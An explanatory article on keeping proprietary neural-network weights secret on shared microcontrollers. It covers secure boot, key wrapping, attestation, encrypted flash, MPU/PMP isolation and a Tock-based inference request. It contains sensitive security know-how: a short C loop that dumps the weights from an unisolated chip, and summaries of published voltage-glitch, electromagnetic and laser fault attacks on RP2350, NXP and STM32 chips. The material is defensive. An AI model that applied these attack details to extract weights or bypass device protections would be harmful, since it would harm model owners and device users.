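# Separating untrusted application code from proprietary model weights on shared embedded devices

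## The device, the weights and the attackers

A microcontroller (MCU) is a small computer on a single chip, with a processor, memory and circuits that connect it to sensors, radios and displays. Watches, cameras and industrial sensors run on microcontrollers, and a growing number of these devices also run neural networks. A trained network consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which the device stores as data and reads whenever it computes an answer. Weights can be expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. If a device runs only its maker's software, the maker can keep the weights secret mostly by keeping outsiders off the chip. But some devices also run applications written by other people, which execute a few thousand bytes away from the model in memory. These devices need to let the applications use the model's answers without letting them read the model.

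### How both end up on one chip

Vakulenko (2020), in *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge*, presented the chip designer Arm's case for running models on small devices: sending raw sensor data to a data centre exposes private information, congests low-bandwidth networks, adds delay, and drains the battery by waking the radio. Rutledge (2025), in *Coral NPU*, which introduced a low-power AI processor design from Google, argued that an assistant meant to accompany its wearer all day has to run on the wearable itself.

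Device makers allow third-party apps because customers like choice. Pebble (2015), for example, described native third-party apps running beside its smartwatch's own firmware on an ordinary microcontroller. The post *(re)Introducing the Pebble Appstore*, written for the watch's revival, lists over 2,000 apps and 10,000 watchfaces, most of them by hobbyists. Designers choose small chips like the Pebble's to extend battery life. Hardin, Scott and colleagues (2018), in *Application Memory Isolation on Ultra-Low-Power MCUs*, compared a typical smartwatch, which lasted about a day, with single-purpose fitness bands that lasted weeks. They worked on a wristband designed to combine long battery life with apps, which meant using a chip without the memory protection that phones have.

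On the Frame smart glasses, one microcontroller with 1 MB of flash and 256 KB of RAM handles both networking and the user's programs, according to Brilliant Labs' *Frame Hardware Manual*. Brilliant Labs lets any companion app send scripts to the glasses over Bluetooth, and these scripts can directly access every peripheral. In *Deploying TinyML on Commercial Smart Glasses*, Krumpl, Corti and colleagues ran a network on the same chip that takes about half a second to detect whether a person is in view. Their model is open, so there was nothing to steal, but a company could put a proprietary model on the same chip.

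Third-party apps for Meta's glasses run on the phone rather than on the glasses and receive only the sensor data, as Road to VR's *New Meta Developer Tool Enables Third-parties to Bring Apps* explains. This is also a strong form of isolation, since the application never runs on the chip that holds the model, but it requires a phone nearby.

### Flash, SRAM and a shared address space

A microcontroller has two main kinds of memory: flash, which holds the program and keeps its contents without power, and SRAM, which holds data that changes while the program runs and loses its contents when the power goes off. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) describes a big embedded system as having a few megabytes of flash and at most one megabyte of SRAM, and a small one as having a few hundred kilobytes or less for both. A phone copies a program from storage into RAM before running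 it. A microcontroller usually doesn't have enough RAM for that, so its processor fetches instructions and constants directly from flash, at fixed addresses.

Peripherals such as the radio, the camera interface and the timers also have addresses, and writing to one of those addresses might send a byte or start a recording. The blogger artemis.sh points out in *Oxide on My Wrist* (2022) that memory protection and device protection are the same thing on these systems, because code that cannot reach a peripheral's addresses cannot use the peripheral. Some peripherals can also read and write memory without the processor, through direct memory access (DMA).

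Microcontrollers normally lack virtual memory. In a phone or laptop, a memory management unit translates the addresses that each program uses into physical ones, so a program may have no address that leads to another program's data. Arm's Cortex-M family is the most popular 32-bit microcontroller design without such a unit. In *SoK*, a study of the family, Tan, Ma and colleagues (2024) list this lack as its leading hardware limitation, since all software modules share one physical address space. Cortex-M chips do offer two privilege levels, and only privileged code, normally the operating system, can change the chip's protection settings. But running an application unprivileged does not by itself hide ordinary memory from it. To do that, the operating system must also program a memory protection unit (MPU), hardware that checks each access by the processor against a small table of address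 regions.

Tan and colleagues examined 1,797 real Cortex-M firmware samples and found that most made little use of the hardware's security features. About 81% of the samples were for chips from one vendor, Nordic, so the finding may not apply to the whole market.

A neural network adds three things to this memory, the first of which is its weights. Each artificial neuron usually computes a weighted sum, *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*, where the *a*'s are the outputs of the previous layer and training sets the *w*'s and *b*. The weights do not change after training, so they can stay in flash. Developers who use TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's widely used software for running models on small devices, typically convert the trained model into source code and compile it into the firmware as a constant, as *EdgeMark* (2025) describes.

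The inference engine is the code that does the arithmetic, and it is also stored in flash. In David and colleagues' design, it reads the model's data structure to find the next operation and the location of its weights, then calls the matching routine. The *a*'s change with every input, so they need working memory, called the activation memory. The application gives the engine one contiguous block of SRAM for this at start-up, because such chips often cannot allocate memory later.

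Activation memory should be protected too. For a layer that computes *y* = *Wx* + *b* from *n* inputs, someone who sees *n* + 1 suitable pairs of *x* and *y* can use basic algebra to recover *W* and *b*, apart from rounding error. *Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats these intermediate values as proprietary and calls for encrypting them whenever they leave protected memory.

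### A chip with nothing in the way

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) tested a protection scheme on a microcontroller with 512 KB of flash and 256 KB of SRAM, using an image classifier of 76.375 KB. The table gives a possible memory map for a hypothetical wearable camera that uses this chip and classifier and also accepts one third-party application, a step counter. The chip and model sizes come from *VECODI*. The other sizes are assumptions, with the engine and activation memory set close to what Krumpl and colleagues measured for their vision models (about 102 KB for the engine and 100 to 115 KB for activations).

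| Start address | Memory | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x08000000 | Flash | Start-up code and operating system | 128 KB |
| 0x08020000 | Flash | Inference engine | 104 KB |
| 0x0803A000 | Flash | Weights | 76.375 KB |
| 0x08050000 | Flash | Third-party application | 64 KB |
| 0x08060000 | Flash | Free | 128 KB |
| 0x20000000 | SRAM | Operating system data and stacks | 32 KB |
| 0x20008000 | SRAM | Activation memory | 100 KB |
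| 0x20021000 | SRAM | Application data and stack | 32 KB |
| 0x20029000 | SRAM | Free | 92 KB |
| 0x40000000 | Registers | Peripherals: camera, radio, flash controller | – |

With no isolation, the step counter can steal the model like this:

```c
const uint8_t *weights = (const uint8_t *)0x0803A000;
for (int i = 0; i < 78208; i++)
    send(weights[i]);
```

This is an ordinary loop that reads memory without exploiting a bug or guessing a password. Excluding radio transmission, reading the 19,552 four-byte words takes under two milliseconds at 110 MHz, even at ten processor cycles per word, while a single classification on this chip takes more than a second. The application's author doesn't need to know the model's address, because the program can send the whole flash and the author can look for the model later on a desktop computer. If the model is in TensorFlow Lite's usual file format,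 the author gets the network's structure along with the weights.

The step counter can write as freely as it can read, so it can overwrite the classifier's output in SRAM or use the flash controller to alter the weights.

Encrypting the weights in flash protects them from somebody who copies the flash of a switched-off device, but not from the step counter. The processor multiplies plain numbers, so the weights have to be in plain form while the engine uses them. On the example chip, the system could decrypt all of them into the free part of SRAM, where they would take up 76.375 of the 92 KB. The step counter could then read them by changing the address in its first line. Decrypting one layer at a time shortens the exposure but doesn't end it, and the step counter could read a decryption key in the shared address space as easily as it read the weights.

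*Tessera* (2026) recovered all the weights of three neural networks from an Nvidia Jetson board, a much larger machine than a microcontroller. It needed no exploit, only the file through which Linux exposes physical memory. Reading that file normally requires administrator rights, but on an unprotected microcontroller every application has equivalent access from the moment it starts.

### Four parties with different interests

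The owner of the weights may not be the company that makes the device. Vakulenko allowed for firmware and model coming from different companies, each with its own update schedule. Staff at the maker's factory who have access to the decryption keys could then leak them. Some owners also license a model for a fee per device or even per inference, and a maker who controls all the software could copy the model or undercount its use.

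The maker also has reason to be cautious about the model owner's inference code, which is large and may contain bugs. If the maker runs it with full privileges, a bug in it endangers the device's keys and updates. The application developer wants access to the sensors and perhaps to the model's outputs. The developer also has secrets, such as a login token or a customer's health data, which neither a rival application nor a careless model supplier should see. The user, who bought the device and carries its camera and microphone around, may distrust all three companies and may also want to reverse-engineer the model.

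NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024) described these conflicts before much of the work on microcontrollers appeared. The security consultancy's report grew out of a commission from Google, at a time when computer makers were adding dedicated AI buttons to their machines. It lists the model, as intellectual property, among the assets to protect, along with the user's data and the separation between accounts on one device. The likely attackers include malware developers and ordinary users who want to remove a model's filters. The report also warns that a customer tied to one AI vendor depends on that vendor's security practices.

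Much of NCC Group's analysis applies to wearables, but its hardware assumptions do not. NCC Group reviewed published research, mostly on graphics processors, and assumed that other accelerators would behave similarly. For physical separation, it pointed to a unit that restricts which memory an accelerator can reach. Tan and colleagues found no such unit in the Cortex-M design, only substitutes that some vendors add to recent chips.

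### What to protect, and from whom

Secrecy of the weights is the main concern here. Training them is expensive, and Vakulenko noted that a stolen model can also reveal something about its training data and helps an attacker craft inputs that fool it. Integrity of results matters whenever something acts on them. Kiri and colleagues mention automatic braking and heart monitoring, where a forged result could hurt someone. Availability, meaning that the model runs when the user needs it, gets much less attention. Neither Kiri and colleagues nor VanNostrand and colleagues guarantee protection against denial of service, so a hostile application may still be able to stop the classifier even where it cannot read or falsify anything.

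How hard it is to keep the weights secret depends on the attacker. The weakest attacker with code on the device is an unprivileged application, such as the step counter once the operating system has restricted it. It can run arbitrary code within its own memory, call the functions that the system offers, and pass them misleading addresses to try to make privileged code read the weights for it. The application may not be malicious, but a stray pointer in a badly written app does the same damage as a deliberate one.

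Code that has taken over the operating system, however, can rewrite the memory protection settings that restricted the application. Such a takeover is plausible. Tan and colleagues analysed 310 reports of software bugs in Cortex-M systems from 2017 to 2023, in products of nine hardware vendors and seven operating systems. VanNostrand and colleagues assumed that an attacker who controls the operating system succeeds if the model is ever unencrypted in memory that the operating system can reach. Stopping this attacker requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that hardware isolates from the main software, including the operating system. On Cortex-M chips, the TEE is usually built on Arm's TrustZone-M, which divides the chip into a Secure and a Non-secure world.

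A person holding the device can bypass the software. The easiest way is through the debug port, which, if left open, gives access to all memory at any time. Many chips can block such reads, but Tan and colleagues found that only 32 of 1,458 Nordic firmware samples switched the block on, and researchers have bypassed several vendors' versions of it. Harder methods include disturbing the supply voltage so that the processor skips a check, and measuring power use. Opening devices one by one is slow, but a thief needs to succeed with only one because every unit normally carries the same weights.

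A permitted user who only queries the model has less access than any of these attackers, but memory protection does nothing against such a user. With enough well-chosen inputs, the user can build a similar model from the answers alone, an attack known as model extraction. Limiting the number of queries makes this harder, but Kiri and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the model's owner.

Security claims are hard to compare without knowing which of these attackers each design is meant to stop. Kiri and colleagues, for instance, assume a hostile operating system and a thief who copies the flash memory, but exclude attacks that use voltage glitches or power measurements.

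A defence's trusted computing base (TCB) is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the defence to hold. A smaller TCB is easier to check, though small is relative. Tan and colleagues counted over 117,000 lines of code in Trusted Firmware-M, a standard package for the Secure world. On the example chip as it stands, the TCB for the weights includes all the software in the memory map, even the step counter.

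## Secure boot, encrypted storage and keys

When the example camera powers on, its processor runs with full privileges and nothing yet restricts what code can read. Software has to set up the barriers that keep the step counter away from the weights, but that software is stored in flash, where somebody may have changed it. Secure boot therefore has each boot stage check the next stage's signature before running it. The maker signs its software with a private key, which it keeps, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. The public key need not be secret, but nobody must be able to replace it.

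### From power-on to the first inference

The table follows the camera through such a start-up. Real chips merge or reorder some steps, but the third-party application should always come last.

| Step | Takes in | Checks | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage code | Fingerprint of the maker's public key; bootloader | Key matches fingerprint; signature matches bootloader | Control to the bootloader |
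| Signature check | Operating system and inference engine | Maker's signature | An approved image |
| Version check | Version number in the image; stored minimum | Version is not below the minimum | Permission to run the image |
| Isolation | Memory regions listed in the approved image | Settings read back as written | Boundaries locked until reset |
| Key release | Stored device key; encrypted model key | Earlier steps succeeded; debug port is closed | Model key, to the decryption code or hardware |
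| Decryption | Encrypted weights; model key | Model owner's signature; model version | Plain weights that only the engine can read |
| Application start | Step counter; its list of permissions | Developer's or store's signature | Control to the step counter, without privileges |

No earlier code verifies the first boot stage, so chip makers put it in read-only memory. On Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, this code verifies software against hashes of public keys (Plin, 2026, *Shoot on (Core)Sight*). The hashes are stored in one-time-programmable memory, made of fuses that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues) lists the steps for preparing an RP2350 that holds a secret: writing the secret, writing the hash of the public key, switching on secure boot, and locking down the chip.

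The security company eShard counted more than 17 million instructions for one signature check by MCUboot, an open-source bootloader. At one instruction per cycle, that would take about 0.15 seconds on the example chip. This delay is short compared with a classification that takes over a second, but it matters on a device that restarts often to save power.

A firmware signature normally stays valid forever. If version 3 had a bug that let applications read the weights, an attacker could reinstall it even after version 4 fixed the bug. To prevent this rollback, the maker puts a version number inside the signed part of each image, and the device stores the lowest version it will accept in a counter that only goes up. A simple counter can be made from fuses. The device blows one more at each security release, so 32 fuses allow 32 releases. It should blow the fuse only after the new version has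 started properly, or a faulty update could leave it with no firmware it is allowed to run. Larger devices often keep the version number in an authenticated part of their storage chip, according to *Keyless Entry* (2025), which also describes successful electromagnetic fault attacks on two of the devices it examined.

The isolation step uses the memory protection unit, TrustZone-M or whatever else the chip offers. It should also keep the application from accessing the registers that control clock speed and supply voltage. Yiu (2023), in *What can software developers do about side-channel and fault injection attacks?*, warns that an attacker who controls only the Non-secure world may still be able to cause hardware faults, as researchers have shown on other processors.

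The model key leaves storage only after the device has locked the boundaries, so the unencrypted weights are never in memory that an application can read. The system then wipes its working copy of the key before it starts the step counter.

### Who signs what

The simplest arrangement is one signature over everything. Vakulenko notes that if the maker compiles the model into the firmware, the boot check covers the model too. But the maker then has to sign and ship new firmware whenever the model's owner changes a weight. When the firmware and the model come from different companies, the device needs an additional unchangeable key for checking models. Either the developer or the app store must also sign third-party applications.

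Each key should be valid for only one kind of content. The maker's key covers privileged code, the model owner's key covers data for the engine, and the application key covers code for the application's own region. Without these limits, someone who stole an application key could sign an operating system. If the model owner also supplies inference code, the maker must either approve that code or confine it to its own region.

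The signature on the step counter shows who released it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is harmless. The weight-stealing loop from the unprotected chip would pass the check if its author had a valid key. A store's reviewers might notice a loop that obvious, but they could easily miss a bug that later lets an attacker take over the application with a malformed Bluetooth message. The signature still helps the store withdraw an application or find out who wrote it.

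Separate signatures also allow separate updates. The device writes a new model into free flash, checks it, and only then switches over, so a power failure partway through leaves the old model in place. The example chip has 128 KB of free flash, which can hold a new copy of the model (76.375 KB) or the application (64 KB) but not both (140.375 KB), so the device has to update them one at a time. Each also needs its own rollback counter. With a shared one, a security fix to the step-counting application could make the device reject a good model.

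The model file should list the engine versions it works with, since a new network may use an operation that an old engine lacks. The application should never write to flash directly, because the flash controller can also erase the model. To update itself, the application has to pass the new file to the system.

### Storing and delivering the keys

The simplest place to store a secret key is in the fuses. Plin describes the RP2350's fuse memory as 64 pages of 128 bytes, each with its own lock. Signed firmware can read a key from one page and then lock that page until the next reset. All code that runs before the firmware locks the page is therefore part of the key's TCB.

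Fuses are hard, but not impossible, to read from outside. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, a 2025 account of a prize contest for attacks on the RP2350, describes how the security company IOActive imaged the fuses with a focused ion beam. IOActive could tell whether at least one of two neighbouring cells held a 1, but not which. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each bit of a key as either 01 or 10, because this technique can't distinguish the two pairs. A 128-bit key then takes up 256 cells. In case somebody learns to read single cells, Raspberry Pi also recommends storing a larger block of data encoded this way and hashing it to produce the key.

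Some chips have cryptographic hardware with key storage that software cannot read. Yiu points out that such keys stay protected even if an attacker takes over the secure software. But the attacker could still use the hardware to decrypt the model and get the weights.

A chip can also derive a key from tiny differences in its manufacture, for instance from the values its SRAM cells take at power-on. Engineers call such a circuit a physically unclonable function. The chip holds no key to read while it is switched off, but the measurements vary slightly with temperature and age, so it needs error correction to produce the same key each time. *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (Shakiba, Ghaeini and Dorri Nogoorani, 2026) lists cost and difficult integration as obstacles to using these keys in cheap smart meters.

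The maker must also decide whether all cameras share a key. If they do, every unit can hold the same encrypted file, but anyone who extracts the key from one camera can decrypt the file from any other, along with every later model that uses the same key. The usual alternative has two levels. The model owner encrypts the weights *W* once with a model key *K*, then encrypts *K* separately with the device key *Dᵢ* of each camera *i*:

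file = Enc(*K*, *W*)  and  wrapped keyᵢ = Enc(*Dᵢ*, *K*)

The large encrypted weights file is the same on every device, and only the wrapped copy of its key *K*, a few dozen bytes long, differs. If someone copies the whole flash of camera 1 to camera 2, camera 2 cannot recover *K* and the model will not run. This binds the weights to the device, which helps a model owner who charges per unit.

Binding does much less for secrecy, because a thief still needs to extract *K* or *W* from only one camera. Using a new *K* for each model version would limit the loss to the current version if the owner can identify the compromised camera and stop sending it keys.

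The keys also have to get onto the device without the factory's staff seeing them. Vakulenko describes two ways to do this. The maker can install physically protected equipment on the factory floor, or use chips that were loaded with a first set of keys during chip production or at a trusted distribution site. A chip that already holds keys can receive the model key in encrypted form during assembly, at the customer's first use, or later over the network.

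Late delivery lets the model owner inspect the device's software first, through attestation. Shakiba and colleagues describe the parties involved, including a key broker, a server that stores secrets and releases them only after a successful check. For the camera, the exchange could go as follows:

1. The server sends the camera a random number.
2. The camera signs this number together with the hashes of all the software that it loaded at start-up, using a key unique to the device.
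3. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the key broker sends the model key, encrypted for that camera alone.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer. The hashes record the software as the camera loaded it, so they would not reveal an attacker who took over the operating system later. They also do not prove that any particular inference ran.

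### Where to keep the weights

The model can stay in the chip's own flash or move to a separate flash chip on the circuit board. A thief can unsolder a separate chip or tap its wires, so weights stored there need encryption. A circuit between the external flash and the processor can decrypt the weights as the processor reads them, or the device can decrypt them all into SRAM at start-up. The table shows how much memory each arrangement uses on the example chip, excluding signatures and small buffers.

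| Arrangement | Internal flash | External flash | SRAM for weights | SRAM left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, in internal flash | 76.375 KB | 0 | 0 | 92 KB |
| External flash, decrypted on the fly | 0 | 76.375 KB | 0 | 92 KB |
| External flash, decrypted into SRAM | 0 | 76.375 KB | 76.375 KB | 15.625 KB |

Storing the model in internal flash is the cheapest option if it fits, and it leaves no external wires to tap. Keeping the model secret from someone who has the device then depends on the chip's readout protection.

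Decryption on the fly also uses no SRAM, but only some microcontrollers have the necessary circuit. The processor reads the decrypted weights at ordinary addresses, so the step counter could read them too unless the isolation settings also cover that address range.

Decrypting into SRAM needs no special circuit. The RP2350 normally runs code from external flash but decrypts encrypted firmware into SRAM, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. Its decryption code is designed to resist attacks that measure the chip's power use. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reported that after almost six months nobody had won the company's prize for breaking it. An accelerator that decrypts weights internally could avoid this use of SRAM, but small chips rarely have one.

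Encryption hides the weights but does not by itself stop anyone from changing them. Circuits that decrypt on the fly often use a method called counter mode, because it lets them start reading at any address. The circuit computes a stream of pseudorandom bits from the key and the address, and combines it with the stored bits by exclusive-or:

plain bit = stored bit ⊕ stream bit

An attacker without the key can therefore flip a bit of the plain weight by flipping the same bit in storage. Suppose an 8-bit weight has the value 5, or 00000101 in binary. Flipping its first bit gives 10000101, which stands for −123. The engine would compute with the new value and show no error. With other encryption methods, the altered block would decrypt to random numbers, which also ruins the model. An attacker could also put back an older model encrypted with the same key.

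The remedy is a signature or an authentication tag, a short value that only someone with the key can compute. If the device copies the weights into SRAM, it can check the copy once, and later changes to the external flash won't affect it. If the device decrypts the weights on the fly, the hardware would have to check each block as it reads it, because someone could replace the flash contents after a check at start-up. At 16 bytes of tag per 256 bytes of weights, the example model would need 306 tags, or about 4.8 KB of extra flash.

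This weakness has also undermined code protection. Humanativa's *Fault Injection* describes an attack by Delvaux, Mune and colleagues on the ESP32, a popular Wi-Fi microcontroller, with both secure boot and flash encryption enabled. They altered the encrypted flash to set a checksum to a value they chose, then used that value and a single electromagnetic pulse to run their own code.

### Debug ports, readout and execute-only memory

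An open debug port defeats all of these protections. Vakulenko recommends tying debug access to the device's life cycle, which runs from assembly and testing through key installation to normal use, with a separate debug state that only authorised parties can activate. Application developers still need to debug their own code on real devices. TrustZone-M chips allow this because, as Yiu explains, the Secure and Non-secure worlds have separate debug permissions. A developer could debug the step counter in the Non-secure world while the Secure world, which holds the weights, stays closed to the debugger.

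Readout protection, which blocks outside reads of internal flash, fails in several common ways, according to NCC Group's *Microcontroller Readback Protection*. Some chips only partly restrict the debug port. Others let an attacker erase one block of flash without erasing the rest, and new code in that block may be able to read the others. Bootloaders with their own read commands can also expose the flash contents, and fault attacks can defeat some protections. Researchers had already extracted protected flash from the STM32F2 and STM32F4, which several cryptocurrency wallets use, but their methods could destroy the data. The 2026 Recon conference talk *Failure Is Not an Option* presented three years of work on making the extraction repeatable and reliable.

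Some chips also offer execute-only memory, from which the processor can fetch instructions but not read data. It can hide the inference engine's code from the step counter, but it does not suit weights, which the engine has to read as data. A developer could build the weights into the instructions as constants, but the engine would need rewriting. A four-byte Cortex-M instruction typically carries at most two bytes of constant, so the 76.375 KB of weights would also grow to at least 152.75 KB. Even then, an application that could jump into the region might run those instructions and find the constants in the processor's registers.

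### Fault attacks on the start-up

All these checks assume that the processor executes its instructions correctly. In a fault attack, an attacker briefly disturbs the chip, for instance by dropping the supply voltage, so that it skips an instruction or misreads a value. Yiu stresses that TrustZone was not designed to prevent these attacks. Software can make them harder by checking important conditions twice, storing critical values in two forms, and treating every result as a failure until proven otherwise. Programmers then have to inspect the compiled code, because compilers tend to remove checks that look redundant.

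These measures mostly assume a single fault. In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) showed that causing several faults in one start-up is practical. Their main targets were two NXP chips with TrustZone-M that store a critical setting in two registers, so that skipping one write would cause a detectable mismatch. The researchers used four timed voltage drops to skip the step that activates the TrustZone-M memory map, both writes that activate a second checker on the memory bus, and the instructions that prepare the switch to the Non-secure world. Non-secure code could then read all the Secure memory.

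The first fault alone worked in 45% of attempts, the first three together in 0.23%, and all four in about three attempts per million. A million attempts took a day and a half, so the full attack succeeded about once every half day. The attacker needed physical access, small changes to the circuit board, and some knowledge of the firmware. The chip makers' public example code supplied most of that knowledge.

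The method also worked on the STM32L5, with fewer faults. Going by Shakiba and colleagues' description, that chip has the same clock speed and memory sizes as the example chip. A thief could install an application that copies memory, such as the step counter from the unprotected chip, then repeat the faulty start-up until the application could reach the weights. Saß and colleagues proposed adding random delays before each critical write so that the attacker cannot learn the right moments. They calculated that delays of zero to nine cycles before each of two writes would make a double fault 100 times less likely.

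The RP2350 already had random delays, voltage-glitch detectors and a coprocessor for checking the boot code when Raspberry Pi offered its prize in 2024, but attackers still defeated its protections. Besides the fuse imaging, Raspberry Pi's account describes four fault attacks, all of which require physical access to the chip. The A4 revision, released in July 2025, fixes all four but not the fuse imaging.

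| Fault | Access needed | What it bypassed | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut to the fuse memory during start-up | One supply pin | Debug lock | Redesigned circuitry in A4 |
| Voltage glitch during a restart over USB | Supply line and USB port | Signature check | Fuse setting that disables one restart mode; A4 boot code |
| Two electromagnetic pulses | Coil on top of the chip; USB port | Lock on a page of fuses | Disabling the USB bootloader; A4 boot code |
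| Laser pulse | Package ground open at the back | Signature check | A4 boot code |

Muench and colleagues give two reasons why the detectors missed some of these faults. The manufacturer had calibrated them for a 150 MHz clock, but the USB bootloader runs on a slower one. Electromagnetic pulses can also affect a small area of the chip without disturbing the places where the detectors measure. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how effective its detectors were and how much laser attacks cost.

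In other bootloaders, the weak point was the cryptographic code. Schneider, Auer and Wagner (2025), in *Fault Attacks on ECC Signature Verification*, examined MCUboot and wolfBoot, two open-source bootloaders with added protection against faults. The libraries that do the signature arithmetic had no such protection, and skipping one instruction in them was enough to make the device accept a forged signature. Yiu noted in 2023 that one of these libraries, Mbed TLS, came with no guarantee against faults. Schneider and colleagues propose countermeasures inside the libraries, and wolfSSL's *Vulnerability Disclosure* warns users who rely on its library for secure boot.

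Plin attacked the improved A4 revision of the RP2350 and published the results in November 2026. The chip stores eight copies of its permanent debug lock, but an ordinary register without such redundancy can override the lock while the chip runs. Laser pulses at two points 1.7 micrometres apart set the register's bits and reopened debugging of the Secure world. After calibration, this took as little as five seconds. The attack required an opened chip and about $250,000 of equipment, and Plin demonstrated it on one specimen.

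After a normal start-up, Plin could not read the test secret in the fuses through the reopened port, because the firmware had already locked that page. Plin therefore used the chip's rescue mode, which resets the page locks to their stored settings and stops before any of the maker's firmware runs. The stored setting allowed Secure reads, so a second round of laser pulses exposed the secret. An attacker might not need rescue mode to read weights that the device had already decrypted into SRAM, since a Secure debugger can halt the processor and read whatever Secure software can read.

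Plin argues that firmware cannot fully prevent this attack, because the attacker can halt the processor or keep the firmware from starting. The remedy is a new version of the chip that gives the debug register the same redundancy as the stored lock.

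## Memory protection units and isolated processes

After a successful secure boot, the camera runs approved software, and the unencrypted weights are at known addresses. The device then has to stop the step counter from reading them. Most microcontrollers that can do this use their memory protection unit (MPU).

### How the hardware checks an access

Each entry in the MPU's table gives a region's location and says whether code may read, write or execute there, with separate permissions for privileged and unprivileged code. STMicroelectronics' *Introduction to memory protection unit management on STM32 MCUs* (2025) lists eight regions for the smaller Cortex-M cores and up to 16 for the larger ones. To run the step counter, the operating system needs only two:

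| Region | Addresses | Contents | Unprivileged code may |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0x08050000–0x0805FFFF | Application code | Read, execute |
| 1 | 0x20021000–0x20028FFF | Application data and stack | Read, write |

The weights are safe because they are not in this table. When the weight-stealing loop makes its first read, the following happens:

1. The processor, running unprivileged code, tries to load a byte from 0x0803A000.
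2. The MPU compares this address with both regions and finds no match.
3. The MPU blocks the load and raises a fault.
4. The processor jumps to the operating system's privileged fault handler, which can look up the forbidden address in a register and stop the application.

Arm's (2022) guide to memory protection on recent Cortex-M chips describes a default map that the operating system can turn on. It lets privileged code, such as the kernel, use any address outside the listed regions, so the kernel doesn't need regions of its own. The MPU does nothing until software enables it, and by default the processor bypasses it while handling the most serious faults and interrupts, so the code that handles them is part of the trusted computing base (TCB) for the weights.

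Chips that use RISC-V, an open alternative to Arm's processor designs, have a similar unit called Physical Memory Protection (PMP). According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Privileged Architectures* (2021), user mode has no access to memory until one of up to 64 entries grants it, while machine mode, the most privileged, has full access by default. Machine mode can lock an entry so that it also applies to machine mode and can't be changed until reset.

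This lock is a poor fit for weights because a locked entry gives the engine in machine mode and the application in user mode the same permissions. RISC-V International's *"Smepmp" Extension for PMP Enhancements* describes an extension that adds locked entries that allow access from machine mode only. The boot code could use one to keep the weights readable by the kernel and inaccessible to applications until the next reset, even if a kernel bug later wrote wrong values into the table.

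### Fitting regions around the model

If the inference engine also runs unprivileged, it needs regions for its code, its weights and its activation memory. On chips with the older Armv7-M design, such as the Cortex-M4, a region's size must be a power of two and its start address a multiple of that size. The smallest power of two that holds the 76.375 KB of weights is 128 KB. To reduce the waste, software can switch off any of the region's eight equal subregions. Each is 16 KB here, so the weights need five, or 80 KB.

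The weights also have to move because they currently run from 0x0803A000 to 0x0804D17F, crossing the boundary at 0x08040000 between two possible 128 KB regions. The developer can start them at that boundary, but they would then overlap the application's code, so the code has to move as well.

Armv8-M, the newer design, only requires a region to start and end on a multiple of 32 bytes. The weights take up 78,208 bytes (2,444 × 32), so they fit without padding and can stay where they are. PMP entries can be just as exact, with regions set in steps as small as four bytes. The table gives one layout for the whole example chip that works under the older rules.

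| Memory | Needed | Armv7-M region | Armv7-M start | Armv8-M region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 104 KB | 112 KB | 0x08020000 | 104 KB |
| Weights | 76.375 KB | 80 KB | 0x08040000 | 76.375 KB |
| Application code | 64 KB | 64 KB | 0x08070000 | 64 KB |
| Application data and stack | 32 KB | 32 KB | 0x20008000 | 32 KB |
| Activation memory | 100 KB | 112 KB | 0x20020000 | 100 KB |

The older rules require 11.625 KB of padding in flash and 12 KB in SRAM on this chip. The engine could use the extra SRAM for its stack. But a process can read everything in its region, including the padding, so the operating system must not put other software's data there.

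### One request to the classifier

With these regions, the step counter can run as an unprivileged process, a program with its own memory that the operating system can pause and resume. The engine can also run in its own process, where it can read the weights but not the maker's keys or the step counter's data. Running the engine inside the kernel would be simpler and use no regions, but an attacker could then take over the device with an image that triggers a bug in the engine.

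Tock, an open-source operating system for microcontrollers, supports this second design. *Multiprogramming a 64 kB Computer Safely and Efficiently* (Levy, Campbell and colleagues, 2017) describes the original system, in which the kernel reprograms the MPU whenever it switches to a process. Tock also allows kernel extensions, but these must be written in Rust, and the kernel cannot interrupt one to run another. A classification lasting over a second would hold up the rest of the kernel if it ran in an extension, so the engine should run in a process.

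Suppose the step counter wants to know whether the wearer is on a staircase, and has a 32 × 32 colour image of 3,072 bytes. On Tock, the request could go as follows:

1. The step counter puts the image in a buffer in its own memory and asks the kernel to share the buffer with the engine. The kernel checks that the whole buffer lies inside the step counter's memory.
2. The step counter names a function for the kernel to call when the answer is ready. It then sends the request and gives up the processor.
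3. The kernel saves the step counter's registers and loads the engine's regions into the MPU: its code, the weights (read-only), the activation memory and the shared buffer. It then enables the MPU, switches the processor to unprivileged mode and starts the engine.
4. The engine copies the image into its own memory, so that the step counter can't change it halfway through, and runs the network. A timer regularly interrupts the engine to give other processes a turn, and the kernel changes the region table at each switch.
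5. The engine writes the answer into the shared buffer. The kernel restores the step counter's regions and calls the function it named.

Without the check in the first step, the step counter could give 0x0803A000 as the address of its buffer and have privileged code read the weights on its behalf. In 2017, Levy and colleagues pointed out that FreeRTOS, another operating system for microcontrollers, had this weakness. It could use an MPU to protect kernel memory, but its kernel accepted any address that an application passed to it without checking it.

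The shared buffer also needs an MPU region. Under Armv7-M rules, the image fills six of the eight 512-byte subregions in a 4 KB region. The other two leave room for the answer, but the application must align its buffer to 4 KB.

Levy and colleagues measured 340 processor cycles for a context switch, or about 3 microseconds at the example chip's 110 MHz. A 2025 test of Tock measured about 32,640 cycles for an application to switch to the kernel and back. That figure is probably much higher because the test counted more of the kernel's work. Two such round trips would still take only 0.6 milliseconds, while the classification takes more than a second.

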